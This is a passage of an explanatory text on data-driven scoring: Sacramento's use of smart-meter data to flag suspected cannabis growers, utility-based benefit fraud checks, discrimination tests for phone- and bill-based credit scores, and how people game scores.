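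### How Sacramento chose its suspects

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company in California, gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity for about a decade. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, and a private law firm sued SMUD and the city. Much of the detail about the practice comes from the plaintiffs' court papers, and the court did not need to rule on all of it.

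By 2012 SMUD had given its customers smart meters that record use every 15 minutes or less, according to EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint*. The City of Sacramento says in its *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) that a police captain arranged the lists with SMUD in about 2014, after a rise in violent crime and dangerous building conditions connected with illegal cannabis growing. California legalised growing up to six plants at home in 2016. The following year, Sacramento set a penalty of $500 for each plant above six.

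By July 2023 the procedure was routine. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD, one zip code (postal area) at a time, for homes that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month, 13 times what Salma's household uses. SMUD sent names, addresses and monthly totals. The employee deleted addresses outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then kept only the homes that showed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle of heavy use, because growers commonly light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.

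The second filter removed most of the addresses. According to a log of requests, which the city accepted as accurate and which EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) reproduces, SMUD sent 2,619 addresses in September 2020. The police cut these to 970, and SMUD's final list had 76. In the assumed example, a filter that kept 90% of the flagged growers and 8% of the other flagged households would leave 720 growers and about 1,040 others, raising precision from 6% to 41%. A second signal helps this much only if it is largely independent of the first. A household whose heat pump or air conditioner runs for half the day could pass both filters.

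The filter did not protect the privacy of the households it removed, because the police had already received their names and addresses. In August 2021 SMUD sent the police 146 addresses in one zip code, two of them in the city. SMUD also did not apply the filter consistently in earlier years. Some entries on a 2018 list were marked "non patterned", and an analyst described lists from April 2019 as covering basically anyone who had exceeded 3,000 kWh at any time in the previous year.

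### From 7,000 to 2,800 kWh

EFF reports that the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. City police asked for homes above 5,000 kWh in 2015, 4,000 in 2017 and 3,000 in 2019. The earliest request in the log is for homes using "7 Kwh or more", which would include every home if taken literally. It can reasonably be read as 7,000, since later requests use "4kWh" for 4,000.

The police say they lowered the threshold because growers had bought more efficient equipment to avoid detection. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Twenty 1,000-watt lamps running 12 hours a day use 7,200 kWh a month. Twenty 600-watt lamps use 4,320 kWh, so a threshold of 5,000 kWh would miss them. But efficient lamps bring growers' usage into the range of ordinary large homes, so lowering the threshold to catch these growers also flags more of those homes.

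The log also suggests that the police wanted more leads. In 2016 an officer told SMUD that a lower minimum was fine if it would "still almost guarantee a grow". In February 2019 an officer asked for homes between 3,000 and 3,999 kWh because a superior wanted them. Two months later, an analyst sent four addresses in one zip code and called it "scraping the bottom of the barrel". EFF's petition describes an officer texting that the current leads were "garbage" and asking for a target. The analyst replied that there was "nothing big" but supplied three addresses. In such a system the threshold falls to whatever level gives officers enough leads, whether or not the evidence is good enough.

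SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF. This number isn't enough to calculate the tips' precision, because a home could appear on several lists and nobody has matched the tips to confirmed growers. The programme certainly found some growers. The city imposed nearly $100 million in penalties in two years, which would mean about 200,000 plants at $500 each. Owners had to pay even when a tenant had grown the plants without their knowledge.

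### People who used a lot of power and grew nothing

SMUD's analysts acknowledged that high use could come from air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house. One analyst had used 3,500 kWh the month before, enough to qualify for the police list. When sending one list, an analyst told police that some of the customers had never had a usage pattern typical of growing cannabis. In 2018, the daughter of a woman on a list explained that her mother kept the lights on all the time for safety. Other customers on the lists were mining cryptocurrency, which involves running computers day and night.

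Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, lives in Sacramento County with his elderly mother. In EFF's account of its clients, Nguyen says that two sheriff's deputies came to his home without a warrant at about nine one evening. When he refused to let them in, one pushed the door open, moved his wheelchair aside and searched the house. The deputies found nothing. The visit took place some time between 2015 and 2017, and EFF believes, but has not proved, that SMUD's data prompted it.

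The link is clearer for the second visit, on 29 May 2020. A deputy told Nguyen that SMUD had reported his home for using too much electricity, and accused him of growing marijuana. When Nguyen asked for a warrant, the deputy put a hand on his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD at first denied sharing his data, then admitted it a few days later. EFF attributes his high electricity use to a spinal injury, and the petition also mentions that his house is older. SMUD gave lists to several agencies, including the sheriff's department, which EFF did not sue.

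City police handled most cases more gently. They generally sent a warning letter if a home on the final list had used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh, and investigated further if it had used more or if they had dealt with the occupants before. The letter gave people 30 days to correct any violation and invited them to contact a sergeant. If nobody got in touch, the police typically asked SMUD for new readings and investigated if the high use continued.

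A milder response to weaker evidence is sensible, but the follow-up probably made precision worse. Growers who get the letter can switch off their lamps, but people who need the power for an illness or a heat pump can't cut their use, so households with innocent reasons are more likely to remain on the list. They can get off it by phoning the police to explain, which some people will be afraid to do. The letters were also only in English and Chinese.

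### The evidence on Asian customers

In the two years before September 2019, 86% of the city's penalties went to owners with recognisably Asian names. This doesn't show whether the police targeted Asian residents, because nobody knows what share of illegal growers were Asian. The figure could result from a programme that looked harder at Asian households or from one that treated everybody alike in a city where most large growers rented from or belonged to one community.

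The messages between analysts and officers are stronger evidence. EFF quotes an analyst who found a home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian" (4k refers to electricity use), and another remark that "multiple Asians have reported there". According to the petition, an analyst also left homes in a mostly white neighbourhood out of a search, and a police officer deleted the non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. If this is right, analysts and police unofficially used ethnicity as well as the kWh threshold to decide who was a suspect.

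### The defence and the ruling

The city argued that the programme was a targeted inquiry that asked only for monthly totals, not detailed meter readings, and used them to find growers before a fire, a chemical leak or a violent crime exposed them. The city said it knew of no other effective way to find them that early. It also said that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in how much electricity they receive, and SMUD argued the same in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025). The argument about monthly totals is weaker than it sounds, because SMUD searched the detailed readings for the police and reported which homes matched.

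California law forbids a public utility to share a customer's consumption data unless another law requires it. One such law requires disclosure when police request data in connection with an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had printed that phrase on the form officers filled in. EFF reports that on 20 November 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that regular requests covering whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, were not an ongoing investigation.

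Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) is narrow. It finds that SMUD broke the confidentiality law when it answered requests that were both on its pre-printed form and part of a regular cycle of zip code searches. The court rejected the claim that the programme violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, though EFF disagrees with the court's reasoning. The court ruled in the city's favour, so it found only SMUD at fault. It also held that the Asian American Liberation Network, a community group that joined the suit, had no standing to sue.

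The lawsuit included no separate claim of racial discrimination, so the court did not have to decide whether the programme singled out Asian residents. It also did not decide whether 2,800 kWh was a reasonable threshold or how many tips were wrong. Police may still ask for data in a genuine investigation, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other California courts.

In January 2026 the court ordered SMUD to stop producing zip code lists for police under the investigation exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) gave SMUD 60 days to report what it had done to comply. SMUD had already said that it would "happily comply" and was glad to be rid of labour-intensive requests, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). The motion, filed in March, asks for about $2.09 million in fees, treats the programme as over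 and mentions no appeal. City police had sent no request for these lists since November 2024, a year before the ruling.

### Low use as a sign of living elsewhere

Benefit offices often look for low utility use. Many countries pay more per person to someone who lives alone than to each member of a couple, so a claimant gains by keeping a separate address while living with a partner. In the Netherlands, a project called Waterproof treated low water use as a sign that a claimant was really living in a partner's home, according to *Siri's evil sister* (2021), a post from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Waterproof was a forerunner of SyRI, a wider Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. The government withheld many details of these projects, so it is hard to judge how well the signal worked.

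A low water reading can at most suggest that someone is seldom at home. It can't show where they are or whether they have a partner. A claimant may be in hospital, nursing a parent, working away from home or staying with friends after a violent relationship. Someone who is at home every night may shower at work or at a gym, use a launderette, flush the toilet with rainwater or save water because they can't pay the bill. The water company may also have estimated the reading or recorded it under a neighbour's name.

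Belgium set its threshold in a law passed in May 2016. Utilities must report a private customer to the social security data exchange when consumption is at least 80% above or below the average for a household of the officially registered size. If one person uses an average of 80 litres of water a day, and use grows in proportion to household size, the limits would be 16 and 144 litres a day for a one-person household and 32 and 288 litres for a two-person household.

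| Registered household | Average per month | Reported at or below | Reported at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2.4 m³ | 0.5 m³ | 4.3 m³ |
| Two people | 4.8 m³ | 1.0 m³ | 8.6 m³ |
| Six people | 14.4 m³ | 2.9 m³ | 25.9 m³ |

The lower limit is conservative. A claimant who spends one night in four at the registered address uses about 0.6 cubic metres of water, but the utility doesn't report this. A registered family of six would be reported only if it used about as little water as one person does.

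The upper limit is meant for homes with more residents than the register lists. If a partner secretly moves in with a single claimant, the two use 4.8 cubic metres of water a month and the utility reports them. If both are thrifty and use 70 litres a day each, they stay just under the limit at 4.2. Electricity works less well because people share appliances. If use grows with the square root of household size, a second person adds only 41%, and it takes four people to exceed the average for one by 80%. A water pipe that leaks half a litre a minute, however, raises the use of a person living alone to ten times the average. A wide margin like Belgium's reduces false positives but misses many people who break the rules, and the precision still depends on how common rule-breaking is.

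### Why hit rates mislead

An agency that inspects the people it flags can report a hit rate, the share of inspections that find wrongdoing. If it inspects everyone it flags and the inspectors make no mistakes, the hit rate equals precision. Agencies tend to present a good hit rate as proof that their score works.

Suppose a benefit office has 10,000 single claimants, of whom 300 really live elsewhere. A check for low water use flags 60% of these 300 and 5% of the other 9,700.

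| | Live elsewhere | Live at the address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 180 | 485 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,215 | 9,335 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is 27%, against 3% for claimants picked at random, so the score contains information. But the office sees only the top row. It doesn't know about the 120 people it missed or that the base rate is 3%, so it can't work out how much better the score does than random selection. It can also raise its hit rate by flagging fewer people. In the cannabis example, a threshold of 7,000 kWh gives a hit rate of 48% but misses 70% of the growers.

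Inspecting only flagged people also makes a score seem to confirm itself. If all 180 proven cases have low water use, a model trained on them will learn that people who live elsewhere use little water. It can't learn about those who leave a tap running or lend the flat to a cousin, because inspectors have never visited any of them. The same happens with places. If two neighbourhoods have ten growers each and the police request a list for only one, all the growers in next year's records will come from that neighbourhood. An analyst who left out a white area would produce this result.

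Sacramento's figures have this problem. The city argued that no alternative worked because nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD data. That figure shows how heavily the police relied on the data, but it would be the same whether the lists found almost every grower or only a tenth of them. The base rate may also be circular. In 2017 the head of the city's cannabis office estimated that 1,000 homes in the city had illegal growing, and the petition says this estimate came from SMUD's lists. The calculation at the start uses this estimate, although SMUD also serves customers outside the city.

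Inspecting a random sample of the people whom the score did not flag can show roughly how many it missed, which the hit rate alone cannot. If the benefit office checks 400 of its 9,335 unflagged claimants and finds five living elsewhere, it can estimate that the score missed about 117. With only five cases, the true number could be between about 40 and 270, so the score flags between 40% and 80% of the claimants who live elsewhere.

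Random checks inconvenience innocent people, so the office should make them as light as possible, for example by adding a few questions to claimants' yearly review. Inspectors shouldn't know which claimants the score flagged, because an inspector who expects fraud may take a single toothbrush as evidence that nobody lives there, but ignore it in the home of a claimant who wasn't flagged.

When the behaviour is very rare, a sample of ordinary size usually contains no cases. Of the 636,220 unflagged households in the cannabis example, 200 are growers, so a sample of 400 would contain none about 88% of the time. That result would still be compatible with as many as 4,800 missed growers. Police also can't enter random homes without a warrant. They can instead collect cases that came to light in some other way, such as through a fire or a neighbour's complaint, and count how many the score had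 flagged beforehand. If it had flagged 30 out of 40, it probably catches about three-quarters of the growers who come to light in these ways. The count would still leave out careful growers who never have a fire or annoy a neighbour.

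## Testing a score for discrimination

Many countries forbid lenders, insurers and public offices from basing decisions on protected traits such as ethnicity, sex or disability. The Sacramento analysts allegedly used such a trait directly by picking out Asian names. A lender can unintentionally do similar harm if the signals in its score act as proxies for a protected trait. Lending is a good test case because lenders eventually learn who repaid.

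### How phone and bill records enter a credit score

Where few people have a credit history, an applicant for a small loan may agree to let the lender see their call records. Software turns these into features similar to those in the poverty scores, such as the number of contacts and the regularity of top-ups. A model trained on past borrowers, with repayment as the reference measure, then estimates each new applicant's chance of default, meaning failure to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above a threshold.

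American mortgage lenders use narrower data. A phone company, electricity supplier or landlord tells a credit reporting agency whether a customer paid on time, and the agency keeps a record, called a tradeline, for each account. The credit score counts on-time and late payments. It does not use data on whom the customer called or how much electricity the home used.

Björkegren and Grissen's *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2020) is an early test of call records. A South American phone company had moved some customers from prepaid airtime to monthly bills, which amounts to a small loan. The fifth of customers whom their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. Among customers with thin credit files, it predicted default better than models built on credit bureau data, and it did about as well for customers with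 no file. But people may treat a cash loan differently from a phone bill.

In a four-country comparison published in 2026, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues found that phone records correlated moderately well with what households owned and hardly at all with their stated income. This is a possible reason why phone records predict repayment. A phone-based credit score may therefore sort applicants partly by wealth and by where they live, both of which can correlate with ethnicity.

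### Why deleting the column does not help

Suppose a lender removes sex from its data and scores applicants only on whether they phoned fewer than 20 people last month. To check the rule, it first lends to 200 applicants chosen at random, regardless of score.

| | Women, few contacts | Women, many contacts | Men, few contacts | Men, many contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
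| Defaulted | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Repaid | 63 | 27 | 12 | 72 |

Many of the women, like Salma, share a phone with their husband, so the log shows only some of their contacts. Among women, 10% default whether the log shows few contacts or many, so the number of contacts does not predict repayment. Among men, 40% of those with few contacts default, compared with 10% of the other men.

Without data on sex, the lender sees only that 15 of the 90 borrowers with few contacts defaulted (17%), compared with 11 of the other 110 (10%). If it refuses any category with a default rate above 15%, it turns away everyone with few contacts, which is 70% of the women and 20% of the men. Yet only 10 of the 100 women defaulted, compared with 16 of the 100 men.

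Deleting the sex column made things worse here. A lender that used sex in its score could refuse only the 20 men with few contacts and lend to 70 more women at the same 10% default rate. The law usually forbids that, but the lender can still ask who else uses the phone and ignore the contact count for shared handsets.

### Three tests

The prediction test measures how well the inputs reveal the protected trait. The auditor trains a model to guess each person's sex from the inputs alone and computes the AUC on people left out of the training:

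AUC = P(a random woman gets a higher "woman" score than a random man) + ½ × P(they tie)

With contacts as the only input, the AUC is 0.7 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A high AUC shows that a score could reveal the trait, so the auditor should repeat the test with the finished score as the only input. With hundreds of phone features, the AUC will almost always exceed 0.5, and a lender that dropped every revealing input would have few left. The test is therefore best used to decide what to investigate further.

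The error-rate test compares mistakes by group. A false positive here is someone flagged as a likely defaulter who would have repaid.

false-positive rate in a group = good payers refused ÷ all good payers in that group

The false-positive rate, the share of people who would repay but are scored as high risk, is 63 ÷ 90 = 70% for women and 12 ÷ 84 = 14% for men. The samples are small, but the true gap probably lies between 44 and 68 percentage points. If everyone who would repay deserves a loan, the false-positive rate is also the exclusion error. In an aid programme the two rates differ, so the auditor must compare both between women and men.

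In the matched comparison, the auditor checks whether people with the same value on the reference measure get the same decision. With a yes-or-no measure such as repayment, this comparison adds little to the error-rate test, so the auditor divides borrowers into finer groups.

| How the borrower repaid | Women refused | Men refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 42 of 60 (70%) | 7 of 56 (13%) | 57 points |
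| Late, but in full | 21 of 30 (70%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 52 points |
| Defaulted | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 20 points |

To get one number, the auditor averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of women in that row:

adjusted gap = Σ (share of women in row) × (women's refusal rate − men's refusal rate)

This comes to 52 points, slightly more than the raw gap of 50, so differences in repayment can't explain why the lender refuses more women.

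Error rates can differ between groups even when the signal works the same way in each. Suppose a score sorts people into a low-risk band, where 10% default, and a high-risk band, where 40% do, and these rates hold in two ethnic groups. One group has 50 people in each band, and the other has 90 in the low band and 10 in the high one. If the lender refuses the high band, it turns away 30 of the first group's 75 good payers (40%) but only 6 of the second group's 87 (7%). When default is more common in one group, a score that is equally accurate for both will generally refuse a larger share of that group's good payers. The lender then has to choose whether equal accuracy or equal refusal rates for good payers matter more, and past discrimination may be why the default rates differ.

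The auditor can tell the situations apart by comparing the groups' default rates at each level of the score. In the contacts example, 10% of women with few contacts default, compared with 40% of men, so a lender relying on this signal overestimates the women's risk. The lender should replace or drop the signal. Without it, the lender could approve all 200 applicants and 13% would default, which is under its limit.

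All of this depends on the random trial loans, since a lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

### When nobody recorded the trait

Lenders often don't know an applicant's ethnicity, and American credit regulation limits what they may ask. Aiken and colleagues could compare Novissi's scores by sex and ethnic group because a survey had recorded both. Without a survey, auditors can estimate the trait from names and addresses. The Colorado Division of Insurance chose this for insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, using a method from the RAND Corporation called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding:

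P(group | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(place | group)

Leaving first names aside, suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's district is home to 4 in every 1,000 Black residents of the state and 1 in every 1,000 White residents. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%. The auditor can count this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one.

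Errors in estimating race distort the measured gap between groups. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 30. Errors can also make the gap look larger. The method tends to classify Black applicants in mostly White districts as White, and if they are richer and approved more often than other Black applicants, the estimated Black group will seem to fare worse than Black applicants really do.

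A lender can infer little about disability from names and addresses. It can instead invite a random sample of applicants to answer a voluntary question about disability, and have an outside auditor keep the answers away from loan staff. The lender does not need to estimate neighbourhood, since it has the address.

### The dispute over utility bills

Supporters of counting utility and telecom payments want to help people without credit files. The main figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Adopt Alternative Credit Scores* (2026) come from 2010 data, which put the share of American adults with no credit record at about 11% and the share with a record too short or too old to score at another 8.3%. The 11% figure now looks too high, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which produced it, roughly halved it in a 2025 correction and put the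 share at under 3% for 2020. VantageScore, a company that sells a score counting such bills, says it can score about 33 million more people than conventional models, according to California Insider's *Federal Housing Finance Agency Says Rent Payments Can Now Be Used*. People scored for the first time may still get low scores.

Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center, object that many poor households fall behind on energy bills in winter and catch up in summer. For example, a family that can afford 120 dollars a month for energy would fall behind when winter bills exceed that amount and catch up when summer bills are lower.

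| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 200 | 200 | 150 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Paid | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 110 |
| Still owed | 80 | 160 | 190 | 150 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

The family pays nearly the same sum every month and owes nothing by the end of July. If the company reports only debts it passes to a collector, the credit file stays clean. If it reports every month, the file shows six late bills in a row, three of them two months late. A billing plan that spread the cost evenly over the year would leave no late bills, though the family's means would be the same.

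Utility arrears are common. The Century Foundation (a think tank) and Protect Borrowers (an advocacy group) reported in November 2025 that the average overdue balance had reached $789, up 9.7% in a year, and that nearly 6 million households had debts serious enough to go to collectors soon.

Supporters and opponents of monthly reporting are partly describing different people. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone with one rent debt in collection looks better if the file also shows years of on-time rent, and that the same applies to utility bills. Monthly reporting therefore helps someone who usually pays on time but already has one bad mark, and hurts someone who often pays late but always before the debt goes to a collector. Reporting only on-time payments, with the customer's consent, would protect the second person, although lenders would learn less from that record.

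Vallarino (2025), in *Data for Inclusion*, simulated adding good repayment behaviour to credit scores in Uruguay, where conventional scores had counted only defaults and arrears. The data covered loans and credit use, so the results only suggest what adding utility bills might do. Scores rose most for households in the third to sixth tenths by income, while the poorest two tenths gained almost nothing, probably because they had too little formal credit. The simulated poverty rate fell from 9.2% to 8.4%, assuming that lenders cut interest rates by 15% to 30% for people whose scores improved. Vallarino applied those cuts to survey households without observing their loans.

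A lender can test how bill data affects its own customers by scoring them with and without it. It should count how many move above the threshold and how many move below it, by income and by protected group, and then repeat the error-rate test.

### American mortgages and the retreat from disparate impact

Scores that count such bills have now reached the main American mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of the country's home loans, had long relied on an older FICO score. On 22 April 2026 they began accepting loans from approved lenders that used VantageScore 4.0, according to *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), published by their regulator, the FHFA. WTOP's *It's Official* (2026) describes this change as the start of a pilot. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans, said it would permit VantageScore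 4.0 and a rival, FICO 10T. Both scores count rent, utility and telecom payments where a credit file contains them.

The immediate effect on people without credit files is probably small. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 estimate that credit agencies received rent payment records for only 1.7% to 2.3% of adults in rental housing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also require at least three credit tradelines or four tradelines of other kinds, which many people who pay in cash don't have.

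As lenders gained new signals, the federal government removed one reason to test them. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. In the contacts example, a court applying the doctrine would look at the gap between women and men, the lender's reason for counting contacts, and whether another signal would serve as well. On the same day as the mortgage announcement, the CFPB removed this "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* sets out its position that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The Bureau had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Under it, the lender in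 the example would probably break federal credit law only if it had intended to exclude women.

Civil rights and community development groups sued on 29 October to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In January, the federal housing department proposed removing disparate-impact rules that date from 2013 and cover housing, including home loans (HUD (2026) gives their history). It argued that courts should decide such questions, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

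Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a full disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is statistically meaningful. It argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

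The complaint about statistics is reasonable, because a gap among a few dozen applicants can easily arise by chance. The argument about race-conscious decisions is weaker where a lender can fix the problem for everyone at once, for example by dropping the contact count. It is stronger where every useful signal is related to race, because a lender that chooses signals to narrow a racial gap is in some sense taking race into account.

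### Colorado's rule for insurers

Colorado's *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) requires insurers to test for this kind of discrimination. It covers outside information that supplements traditional underwriting (the assessment of an applicant's risk), such as credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and home ownership. The list is open-ended, so utility payment records would probably count too.

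The law prohibits insurers from using such data if the data correlate with a protected trait, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome goes beyond what the data's reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, such as expected losses, can justify. Insurers don't have to ask customers for their race or any other protected trait.

A Colorado regulation for life insurers took effect in November 2023, and the state Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. The regulation requires insurers to have a system for detecting discrimination by race, but not by other traits the law protects, such as sex, religion and disability. Insurers must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, put the board or one of its committees in charge, monitor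 the models for drift, and give a customer who receives an adverse decision enough information to act on it. They remain responsible for scores they buy from other companies. Car and health insurers had to file their first full compliance reports by 1 July 2026.

The regulation leaves the test itself to separate rules. The Division's 2023 draft of those rules, written for life insurers, sets out these steps:

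1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and address.
2. Fit a regression of approval on race, holding constant policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use if the insurer wishes.
3. Stop if the difference from White applicants is not statistically significant or is under five percentage points.
4. Otherwise, regress approval on every underwriting variable, once without race and once with it. If the weight on any external variable changes, the insurer must treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

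A parallel test covers premiums, with a trigger of 5% above the average price.

Under the draft, an insurer that approves 95% of White and 91% of Black applicants passes, although it refuses Black applicants almost twice as often. A small insurer that approves 810 of 900 White applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants also passes, because the 10-point gap is not statistically significant with so few Black applicants. The fourth step can also miss a variable that partly stands in for race. If a formula sets premiums entirely from the listed variables, those variables already explain every price, and adding race changes no weights. If human judgement or an imperfect regression leaves something unexplained, adding race will nearly always shift the weights a little, and the draft allows no margin for this. A regression that predicted claims instead of the insurer's own decisions would show whether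 a variable was partly standing in for race. It would also be closer to the legal test, which is whether the harm exceeds what expected losses justify.

The Division has not adopted the draft. The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024, according to Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* of October 2025, the Division excused life insurers from describing their tests in that year's report but expected descriptions in later ones. The Division changed this policy on 10 June 2026, and life, car and health insurers now need not describe any testing until it adopts testing rules for their line of business, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

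## Predicting how people will respond to being scored

A scorer trains and tests a score on records that people left before the score existed. Once the score determines who gets a loan or a benefit, people have a reason to change their records. A strategic response is a change in behaviour or records made to get a better decision. A scorer can often predict such responses before launch by estimating, for each signal, how much a person would gain from improving it and how much money or effort that would take.

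Suppose officials wrongly count a village plot that Karim sold without registering the sale, so the made-up formula gives Salma's household 116 when it needs a score below 100. At 0.2 points per kWh, the family could get below 100 by using over 80 kWh less a month, which would mean switching off the refrigerator. It could also list three relatives who live elsewhere as household members, each lowering the score by 6 points, or Karim could register the sale.

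### Kinds of response

Where nobody checks the answers, false reporting is the easiest response. Some Jordanian applicants changed their declared expenses to get a form through. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, mention stories of Colombian families who borrowed children for the interview. False reports make the score less accurate, and where places are limited, they can cause a family that answered honestly to lose a benefit.

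Real changes in behaviour can also hurt the family. If Salma gives up her refrigerator to look poorer, she has no cold drinks to sell and the household becomes poorer. Occasionally the change makes the decision more accurate. Cutting 10 kWh would bring Salma's family within the 200 kWh rule and lead to the right decision, though the family would have to manage with less electricity. Some changes, such as saving money, are useful in themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people said that getting larger digital loans was one of their main reasons for saving in mobile money accounts.

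People can change their records without changing their behaviour. A family that uses 360 kWh can put half its rooms on a second meter and appear as two homes using 180 kWh each. A man with eight acres can register four in his brother's name. These moves cost only the fees, and the score then depends partly on who knew about the trick. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a phone lender's approval rules, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. If Karim registered the sale to get a better decision, he would also be changing a record, but he would be correcting it, so a scorer should not treat every change after launch as cheating.

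Officials can alter a family's records without the family's involvement. Mahadevan (2023) compared Indian constituencies after close elections and found that billed electricity use was almost 40% lower in those the winning party held, while satellite images of lights at night suggested that actual use was higher. A poverty score built on those bills would rank the favoured places as poorer than they are and take benefits from poor families elsewhere. Choosing better weights would do little to prevent this, because officials who control the inputs can enter whatever values produce the score they want.

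### The cost of moving a signal

Björkegren and colleagues model how far a person will change their behavior to raise their score. The score is linear, so it multiplies each signal *x* by a weight *β* and adds the results to a fixed intercept *α*. The person gains one unit of value for each point of score but loses value by moving away from their natural behavior. Moving a signal by a distance *d* reduces the value by ½ × *c* × *d*², where *c* measures how hard the signal is to change. The loss from the first extra phone call is therefore almost zero, and each further call adds a larger loss than the last. The person stops when the next step would lose as much value as it gains, at *d* = *β* / *c*.

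With several signals, the costs form a table *C* with a row and a column for each signal, and the formula becomes

behaviour after launch = x + C⁻¹β

where C⁻¹, the inverse of the table, plays the part of dividing by *c*. The diagonal of the table holds the cost of moving each signal on its own. The other entries cover signals that move together, as when someone who wants more incoming calls sends texts asking friends to ring.

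In a simple example, a score uses one signal, with a weight of 1 and an intercept of 0. Two equally creditworthy applicants both have a natural signal value of 10. Changing the signal takes 2 units of effort for the first applicant and 0.5 for the second, perhaps because the second has more free time.

- The first moves by 1 / 2 = 0.5 and scores 10.5, at a cost of 0.25.
- The second moves by 1 / 0.5 = 2 and scores 12, at a cost of 1.

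The 1.5-point gap reflects only the difference in how easily the two applicants can game the score. Such differences can also put applicants in the wrong order. A more creditworthy applicant with a natural value of 11 and a cost of 10 would move only to 11.1 and fall behind the second applicant.

If everyone had a cost of 0.5, everyone would move by 2, and the scorer could lower the intercept by 2 to recover the original scores. An office that pays the best-ranked people until the money runs out would not need to make this correction, because the order would be the same. People would still have wasted effort moving the signal.

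A fixed threshold leads to wrong decisions in both cases. A lender that accepts anyone who scores 11 or more should refuse both applicants. With a shared cost of 0.5, it accepts both and has to raise the threshold to 13 to correct the error. With costs of 2 and 0.5, it accepts only the second, and no single threshold corrects for both people's changes in score.

### Choosing weights that allow for gaming

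Standard training picks the weights that best fit people's behaviour before anyone was scoring them. The robust rule picks *α* and *β* to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here *y* is the right decision for each person, and β′ multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results. The weights appear twice because the method evaluates each candidate set of weights on the behaviour those weights would cause.

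Suppose the natural values in a population average 10 with a variance of 1, and the right decision for each person equals their natural value. Half the people have a cost of 2 and half a cost of 0.5, whatever their natural value. If the scorer sets the best intercept for each weight β, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + 0.5625β⁴. The first term is the information lost by using a weight below 1, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. The total is lowest at a weight of ⅔.

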